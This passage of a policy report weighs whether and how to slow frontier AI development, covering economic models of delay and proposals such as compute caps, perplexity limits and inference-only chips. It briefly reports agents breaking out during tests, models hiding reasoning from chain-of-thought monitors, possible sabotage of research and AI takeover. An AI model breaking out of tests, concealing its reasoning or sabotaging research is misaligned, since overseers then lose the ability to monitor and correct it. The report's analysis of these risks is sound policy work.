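Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription for how to treat it. *Lab vs. Life* notes that their expectation of gradual change rests partly on policies they believe people can and should choose. Someone who agrees with them therefore still has decisions to make, though probably with more time to correct mistakes.

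### What is urgent even if the sceptics are right

If no self-sustaining acceleration is coming soon, several of these choices are less urgent. Governments could wait for better evidence before banning superintelligence or slowing all frontier training, and waiting would help them avoid the badly designed rules that Karnofsky feared. There would also be more time to argue about who should own the leading projects.

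Controlling agents during tests and internal use cannot wait in the same way. Existing models caused the July incident, and Anthropic's review of its own tests found further break-ins. Whether or not an intelligence explosion happens, a developer must decide before every new test how much freedom to give its agents and who will be able to stop them.

Sceptics and believers both urgently need information from AI companies. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending and how many technical advances come from AI. If a government asks for these figures only after a sudden acceleration, it will have no trustworthy earlier record to compare them with.

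The same reasoning supports the staff letter's request. Methods for verifying a slowdown will take time to develop, and if the sceptics are right, governments can leave them unused. Preparing unnecessarily would do fairly little harm so long as the methods do not become an excuse for needless control, the kind of bad implementation Sutskever warned about.

Irreversible choices, such as publishing a model's weights, also need care now, even if the wider economy changes slowly. Long contracts for compute are easier to undo, but each one makes slowing down later more expensive. Companies are signing them on their own schedule, while the public is still debating whether any decision is urgent.

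## Should AI be developed more slowly?

A slowdown is worthwhile if the reduction in danger outweighs the benefits lost to the delay. Few people dispute this, but those who apply the principle recommend anything from no delay to many years of it. They also disagree about what "slow" means. Dean Ball, who signed the July staff letter, means a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's", as Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Ball wants to moderate an acceleration he expects, which asks much less of companies than stopping.

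### What delay buys and what it costs

The most direct benefit of slower development is more time for alignment research. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to have time to confirm that a company's safeguards work, and he thinks the public needs longer to deliberate about how people should use AI. Slowing down would also help security, because defences take time to install.

Delaying AI by a year gives alignment researchers a full extra year if people do most of the research. But if AI systems do most of it, as AI companies plan, slowing down AI also slows down alignment research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls those plans "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

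The main drawback of delay is that the benefits arrive later. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Even if such cures took a decade to reach everyone, delaying both their development and their rollout by a year would eventually lead to about as many additional deaths as the cures would prevent in a year. The number would be smaller if clinical trials and factories limited how soon the cures arrived, because a year's delay in AI would then postpone them by less than a year.

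Nobody seems to have measured well how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time by pausing or slowing AI development. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, had not seen a great analysis of this. He sketched a case in which frontier training stops but people keep adapting existing models, so the world would keep at least some of the benefits.

### Growth against extinction

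*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, compares the gain in wealth from AI with the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year but has a yearly probability *d* of ending human life. The longer society uses AI, the richer people become and the less likely they are to survive.

To compare the two effects, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. A typical American estimate values a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Society should keep using AI until

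value of a year of life = *g*/*d*.

Suppose *g* is 10% and *d* is 1%, so that *g*/*d* is 10. At first, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and causes an expected loss of life equivalent to 6% of consumption, so it is worthwhile. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. The value of a year of life therefore rises, and society should stop when it reaches ten times annual consumption.

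How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises by one each time consumption grows about 2.7-fold. It rises from six to ten when people become about 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction during those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

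With a coefficient of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches ten when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. Society reaches that level of consumption and stops after 4.5 years, at a 4% risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, it stops after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

The answers differ so much because any coefficient above 1 puts a ceiling on well-being. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's figures imply that the average American already has six out of a possible seven units of well-being. Even unlimited wealth could then improve each year of life by only a sixth, which would not justify much risk. Logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1, has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can justify almost any gamble. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use coefficients above 1.

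The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If *d* is 2%, *g*/*d* falls to five, which is below six, so society should stop at once whatever the coefficient. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, yet with logarithmic utility society should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not use it at all if the risk is 2%.

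The poor have more to gain from such a gamble than the rich, so people in different countries could reasonably disagree about it. Jones's model also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system, though he acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) added that option in an extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in the code, found that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

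### What longer lives change

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. Jones then calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without a doubling of life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
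|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while longer lives raise it to 29%. The ceiling on well-being doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because each additional year is worth living in full. So unless people's appetite for wealth is close to unlimited, the case for developing AI quickly depends mostly on medical advances.

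Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and anyone who agrees with them should accept less risk than the table allows.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's argument centres on longer lives. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In this paper he deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive.

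Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below 33%.

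The 97% figure is a break-even point for average lifespan, and most people would refuse a gamble that only breaks even. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

Launching now or never are also not the only options. If researchers can reduce the risk in the meantime, the question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

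*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). Whenever the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Waiting is worthwhile while the yearly fall in the risk saves more lives than ordinary causes of death take. A few cases show the pattern, with delays in years:

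| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and often pointless if it improves very slowly. Under the model's assumptions, an immediate launch is the best choice at a 50% risk of killing everyone if that risk falls by only 1% a year, because nearly everyone now alive would die before the launch became much safer. This result is a good reason to doubt that the assumptions capture what living people want, since most of them care what happens to the world after they die.

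The model also overstates how many people die during a short wait. It assumes a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year, but the actual 62 million deaths a year are less than 0.8% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. With that lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but it would still be much longer than eight months.

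Bostrom's more elaborate models add discounting of the future, a better quality of life after a successful launch, and risk aversion. In most of them, modest delays are still best. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a fully capable system exists, when researchers can study that system and use it to help them. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

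Amodei also thinks extra time is more useful once researchers have something realistic to study, but he believes current models are already realistic enough. If he is right, the period of fast safety progress has already begun, and hurrying now would waste it.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly until a capable system exists, but not his advice to pause once it does. This sequence is risky because a developer that has hurried to build such a system may be unable or unwilling to pause just when its product is most valuable.

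### If future generations count

Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, which he says in a forum preface to the paper "might never get done". Counting them can justify long delays, as he argued in 2014. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and that a successful superintelligence would remove it. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 29 years, compared with eight months in his original model. The risk at launch is then below 1%.

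In Jones's model, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. For infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting of the future disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because a vast number of future people would enjoy the longer lives.

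That result comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. If society can wait and adopt a safer system later, nearly all of those future people still get their longer lives. The 91% figure is therefore an argument against giving up AI permanently, but it has little bearing on a delay of ten or twenty years.

### Learning before harm becomes irreversible

Some harms short of extinction are also irreversible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, studies how quickly society should adopt a technology when it can learn about the risks over time. It finds that adoption should be gradual and "convex", or slow at first and then faster. This result has more to do with ordinary misuse across many industries than with extinction.

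An example with invented numbers shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth 100 if society adopts it now and 90 if society waits a year. There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it does 300 worth of damage and nobody can withdraw it. Adopting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. If a year's study would reveal whether the technology is harmful, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90, or 72.

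Waiting stops being the better choice if either assumption fails. If society could withdraw a harmful technology at a cost of 10, adopting now would be worth 78. If people learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 12, because they would take the same risk later for a smaller benefit. Since people often learn about a technology by using it, there is a good case for starting with limited, reversible uses.

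Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that if the damage is proportional to the gains in productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the possible damage grows along with the benefits. Companies that don't bear the full cost of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively recommend taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors.

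The economist Joshua Gans reaches a less cautious conclusion, that in many scenarios holding companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. That is plausible for harm that courts can measure and companies can pay for. Liability works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible, and it does not work at all for one after which nobody could sue.

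This research mostly bears on how fast people should use AI, and slower adoption would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. But the same reasoning could apply inside a laboratory, where a developer can gradually give agents more freedom as evidence accumulates.

### Does a pause store up sudden progress?

Many critics of a pause expect AI development to jump ahead afterward, rather than resume at roughly its old pace, as assumed so far. In Bostrom's scenario, governments stop AI development but chips and algorithms keep improving, so developers can use several years of improvements at once when the pause ends.

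Suppose a pause on large training runs lasts for three years. Each year the stock of chips doubles, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result. The first training run after the pause could then be effectively 64 times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that size in three runs, each four times as large as the one before, and could have looked for problems after each run. Bostrom adds that with the pause, society would have no chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between.

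The size of the jump depends on what people pause. In this example, a pause that also stopped research on algorithms would leave an eightfold increase from chips alone. If chip production stopped too, little would build up during the pause. Governments could also require developers to resume in stages. The objection is therefore strong against a ban on large training runs that ends suddenly, but much weaker against a slowdown that also covers research and ends gradually.

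Even a large jump in capabilities after a pause might be acceptable if safety research had made enough progress in the meantime. A developer that knew how to align a much more capable system would have less need for intermediate steps. But if researchers learn mainly by studying each new generation of models, as Amodei suggests, a long pause would leave them without some of the evidence they need.

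Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a broader version of this objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He thinks halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which he compares to "flattening the curve". He thinks AI should go faster when society is comfortable with its security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm society's institutions. In March, he had called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

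*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the March essay, argues that the essay consists mostly of claims and facts without arguments. Leicht's alarm that a government could enact a pause, for example, makes sense only if pauses are bound to turn out badly. The reply is right that this assumption needs an argument. A pause leaves the world in a worse position only if the dangers that build up during it outweigh what people learn, and that depends on how governments design the pause.

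### How much delay is enough?

Lifland and his colleagues want far more delay than Amodei does. They think making the risk very small will take many years, because they doubt anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

They also estimate how much delay Amodei's own measures would cause. In their model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the company's other research continues. They suspect this slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The group calculates that this would postpone the full automation of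 AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These forecasts are very uncertain, but they reveal a gap in Amodei's case. He argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but the measures he has described in most detail seem to provide a few months at best. He would need coordination between companies and governments to get the rest of that time.

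President Trump opposes any slowdown. Alberto reports that he rejected the idea in September because "whoever wins AI wins". This argument concerns rivals and has little bearing on whether the world as a whole would benefit from more time. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post, gives a more general reason to continue. It concedes that going fast may not be safe but argues that a pause would be worse, because it would probably not last and would create destructive incentives.

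Much of the disagreement is about how quickly extra time makes AI safer. If the risk halves every year, the recommended delay in Bostrom's table is less than five years, even when the starting risk is 95%. If the risk is high and falls slowly, the delay is 15 or 30 years. Amodei's position is closer to the first, more optimistic case, and Lifland's is closer to the second. Better evidence about the progress of alignment research could bring them closer together, but it would not settle how much future generations matter.

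They also disagree about what a pause would do to the rest of the world. Amodei considers a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz, repeating a request by the writer Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his main objection is that no such agreement is available. Otherwise, he is claiming that the benefits of continuing justify the remaining risk even without a race, and he would have to explain how large he thinks that risk is.

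## How could the pace of development be set and checked?

Anyone who wants to slow AI development must restrict something specific and check whether companies comply. Several groups published detailed proposals for doing this between August and November 2026. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests asking of each proposal whether the slowdown is conditional on anything, what safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what someone must verify to enforce it.

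Anthropic's delay to its next model is a simple test case. The first six weeks are unconditional, and any further delay depends on how the safety work goes. The delay applies only to pretraining that model, not to the company's other research. To verify it, an outsider would have to know that Anthropic was not pretraining the model early in any data centre it uses.

An unconditional rule, such as a fixed cap of 10% on the share of compute that goes to AI research, slows companies down whether or not any danger appears. A conditional rule takes effect only when, say, a model shows dangerous abilities in a test, so it might slow one company and not its rival. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, prefers conditional rules. It would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere once they cross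 a threshold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, however, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so they want any measure to have few downsides if the dangers never materialise. Making a rule conditional helps with that, but somebody then has to judge whether a company has met the condition, and a company judged to have met it may lose months of sales.

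Rules about safeguards end up restricting inputs too. Suppose a government bans "neuralese", a technique in which models reason in streams of numbers that people cannot read. If a company ignores the ban, the government needs a way to halt its training and verify that it has stopped. Lifland thinks the same is true of every proposal his group has seriously considered.

### Slower development or later release

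A company can also finish a model on schedule and wait longer before selling it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. OpenAI delayed a release when it held back the finished GPT-6.1 Astra, and delayed development when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

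A longer wait before release gives testers more time and protects the public from misuse. It is also easy to verify, since a company can hardly sell a model in secret. But it does not stop agents from misbehaving during tests, and it widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can examine. If a company finished a new model every three months and held each one for six, the public would always be two generations behind, while the company could use its newest model to build the next. According to ChinaTalk, US regulation is nevertheless heading towards release delays.

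### Moving compute away from research

Compute is the most obvious input to restrict to slow development itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two practical reasons: it is measurable, for instance in operations per second, and only a few companies have much of it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, who work with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, describe how an auditor might check what a company does with its chips. The company would first log every job run on its chips, including details such as who ran it, for how long, on which model and whether the results feed into training. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, counting any job that improves both safety and capabilities as capability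 research. Finally, the company would publish the totals and an independent auditor would verify them.

At that stage nobody has slowed down, but the company can now prove how much it spends on making models more capable. The second half of the proposal is to reduce that share. Larsen and Dean give an example, in which the figures do not quite add up to 100%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
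| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research keeps about 30% of the compute it had before, while safety and other research gets nearly three times as much. The company also has 2.7 times as much capacity to sell. If customers want it, the extra revenue would partly offset the loss, though the company could later spend that revenue on more chips and regain some of its speed.

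Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation, separate from their estimate, shows why such a cap would delay progress without stopping it. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% divides research compute by 4.3, or about two doublings. If the company's total compute doubled every year (an invented rate), its research compute would stay about two years behind where it would have been without the cap. Progress would fall behind by less, because the company would keep what it had already learned and its staff would still have new ideas. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible, but it would be shorter if companies added chips faster. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put more durable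 rules in place.

In August, the same group had suggested tighter numbers in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would avoid arguments about what counts as safety research by checking only that the company had published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors.

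Lifland describes two basic ways to cheat on a compute cap. A company can mislabel work on chips the auditors can see, or it can use chips they don't know about. It might also get its research done elsewhere by renting another company's model as an ordinary customer. Mislabelling is probably the harder problem, because the boundary of capability research is vague. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of it, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as permitted work cannot improve capabilities much. That may be difficult to guarantee. For example, a tool that finds mistakes in the code a model writes makes the model safer to use, but the company can also use the tool to train a model that programs better.

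Another weakness is that a cap on compute does not limit what people can achieve with each chip. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thinks more efficient use of compute explains a very large part of the recent acceleration. A cap on research compute does slow the search for such improvements, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Lifland considers this a major advantage over only delaying large training runs. Stopping only the runs would let better methods accumulate for a later jump, as in Bostrom's scenario, and those methods could leak to other developers in the meantime.

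### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers observe "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one.

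A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability that different companies can share. OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", used alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he also published measurements that AI companies usually keep secret.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

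perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*].

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to successive tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

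Pachocki's figures are below 1 because they are logarithms of perplexity. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss, has a minimum of 0. In the example above it is ln 4, or 1.39. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) warns readers not to mistake the numbers for grades between zero and one. They come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own internal code, which the company keeps out of training so that its models cannot simply memorise it. The last two columns of this table assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning:

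| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Small changes in perplexity have accompanied enormous changes in what the models can do. Pachocki explains this by saying that pretraining creates a model's intelligence and later training draws it out. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He finds perplexity useful because it does not depend on choosing the right abilities to test. Today's benchmarks would have made little sense for GPT-2, and those from GPT-2's time were mostly too easy for GPT-4, but OpenAI tracked perplexity throughout.

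He argues for a limit because he thinks AI systems could make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He therefore thinks developers should agree not to go below a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI wants the first milestone to concern monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions.

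Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI has avoided training its models on how this reasoning looks, so the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki thinks this approach is weakening, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can work out more without writing anything down. He suggests a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as one milestone.

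Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity has weaknesses, the most serious being that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated the two as nearly the same. Mowshowitz also doubts that the breakthrough in mathematics at 0.76 shows much, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

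Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki accepts the general point but says lower scores matter because new abilities tend to follow.

The score also has an unknown floor, since some of what programmers write is impossible to predict. This makes it hard to tell how large a step is. Moving from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.5, but 64% if it were 0.65. A regulator who set limits at equal intervals could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence without realising it.

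Comparing log-perplexity between companies' models is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200 each. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead would give both the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests such a measure, called bits per byte. Microsoft and OpenAI happen to divide text in the same way, so Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's. It tested the model on OpenAI's code, with permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

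Under a limit, a company would gain by looking weak on a benchmark, whereas developers normally want to do well and outsiders worry that they have trained on the answers. The company could leave most computer code out of pretraining, score badly on a sample of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. Testing on several kinds of text would make this harder, but much of the checking would have to rely on the other evaluations that OpenAI mentions.

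Mowshowitz reports that, despite these problems, Cotra considers perplexity a natural thing to limit in many possible schemes. But OpenAI has not proposed a limit or a date. Pachocki offers the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast of where new abilities may appear, not as a ceiling. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that the proposal also does not settle what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. The published scores are still useful because they give outsiders a record of progress that does not depend on which models OpenAI chooses to sell.

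### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's proposals are broader and leave more to the law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises the three steps in his September essay. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while restricting China's access to advanced chips.

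In November he turned this into five principles for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* gives the details:

- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
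- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators, in a system similar to bank supervision.
- A speed limit would prevent recursive self-improvement without human participation.
- Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The last principle is close to OpenAI's proposal. Amodei prefers it to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he gives no values either. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

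The speed limit is more specific and restricts a method of research. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a "much more capable" model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, so alignment researchers would have the new model first. Companies could still use older models to speed up their research, which limits how much time the rule can gain.

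The rule's effect depends heavily on how it defines "much more capable." If it applies to improvements of five points or more on a capability index, a company could train five models in a row, each one point better than the last, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the one the company was using when its last waiting period ended.

In August Lifland and colleagues proposed a version that avoids the problem altogether. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, regardless of how much it improved on previous models. If a company produced a new model every three months, its researchers would always be working with one three generations old. The delay would also give people longer to discover that a model is untrustworthy before it can sabotage research or train its successor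 to share its aims.

Either version requires close inspection. An auditor would need to tell internal jobs apart from those of paying customers and confirm that no internal job was running the restricted model. Lifland describes one way around the rule, in which a company releases its model, someone outside uses it for AI research, and the results get back to the company. The exemption for safety work is another gap, since alignment research can also make models more useful.

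Mowshowitz welcomes Amodei's first three principles but thinks they lack effective enforcement. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps a separate safety policy of its own. A company could also game the speed limit if its own staff decide which jobs count as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions, but only if companies let them see the work.

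Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the rules to be mandatory, as they are in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He also thinks companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm caused by carelessness, and that states should be free to go further than federal law.

### Chips that cannot train

Rules about what companies do with their chips would matter less if the chips could not train frontier models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed replacing today's AI chips with "inference-only" ones. Inference means running a trained model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday.

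To train a model, a chip must run it and then calculate how to adjust each of its parameters. An inference-only chip would run models efficiently but restrict the extra operations that training needs. Designers could go further and make chips that run only approved models. Under the plan, manufacturers would stop producing chips capable of training for about ten years. People could keep using existing models, and more cheaply if the new chips worked well, but neither humans nor AI systems could efficiently train new ones.

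The plan relies on the chip industry's dependence on a few suppliers. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the precision mirrors inside those machines. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply. Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closest to producing everything itself but still has to buy some components abroad.

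Existing chips are the more immediate problem. Governments would have to find and register most of them and verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to help, because a business that hides millions of dollars of equipment from the tax authorities can't claim deductions for it. The tools for checking what a registered chip is doing are still under development.

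He thinks small violations would not matter much. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, so someone with 5,000 hidden chips would need about seven to ten years to repeat it. But that assumes no progress in algorithms. If better methods halved the necessary compute every year, after three years the same chips could do the job in 10 to 15 months. So a pause enforced through hardware becomes easier to evade the longer it lasts, unless it also slows research on algorithms.

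Chips that are good at inference may still be usable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that people could probably convert some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. New chips would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training, and to stay that way even when skilled engineers tried to overcome the restriction. The report rates this approach as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to four years.

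Training and inference also overlap in a more basic way. Much of modern training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the company then adjusts it towards the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so a cheat could presumably do that part on legal chips and reserve a small hidden stock for the adjustments. Restricting each chip to approved models would help, because a secretly modified model would not be on the list.

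Fithian and Holliday studied only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause and each needs proof that the other is doing so. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be finding the political will. The proposal is much more drastic than the others. Manufacturers would need time to start making training chips again, which makes the pause credible to a rival but also difficult to relax quickly if it turned out to be a mistake.

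### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | When it applies | What it restricts | How people would check it | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reallocation | All the time, in its simplest form | Share of compute for capability research | Independent auditors examine logs of every job | Mislabelled work, hidden chips, more efficient research |
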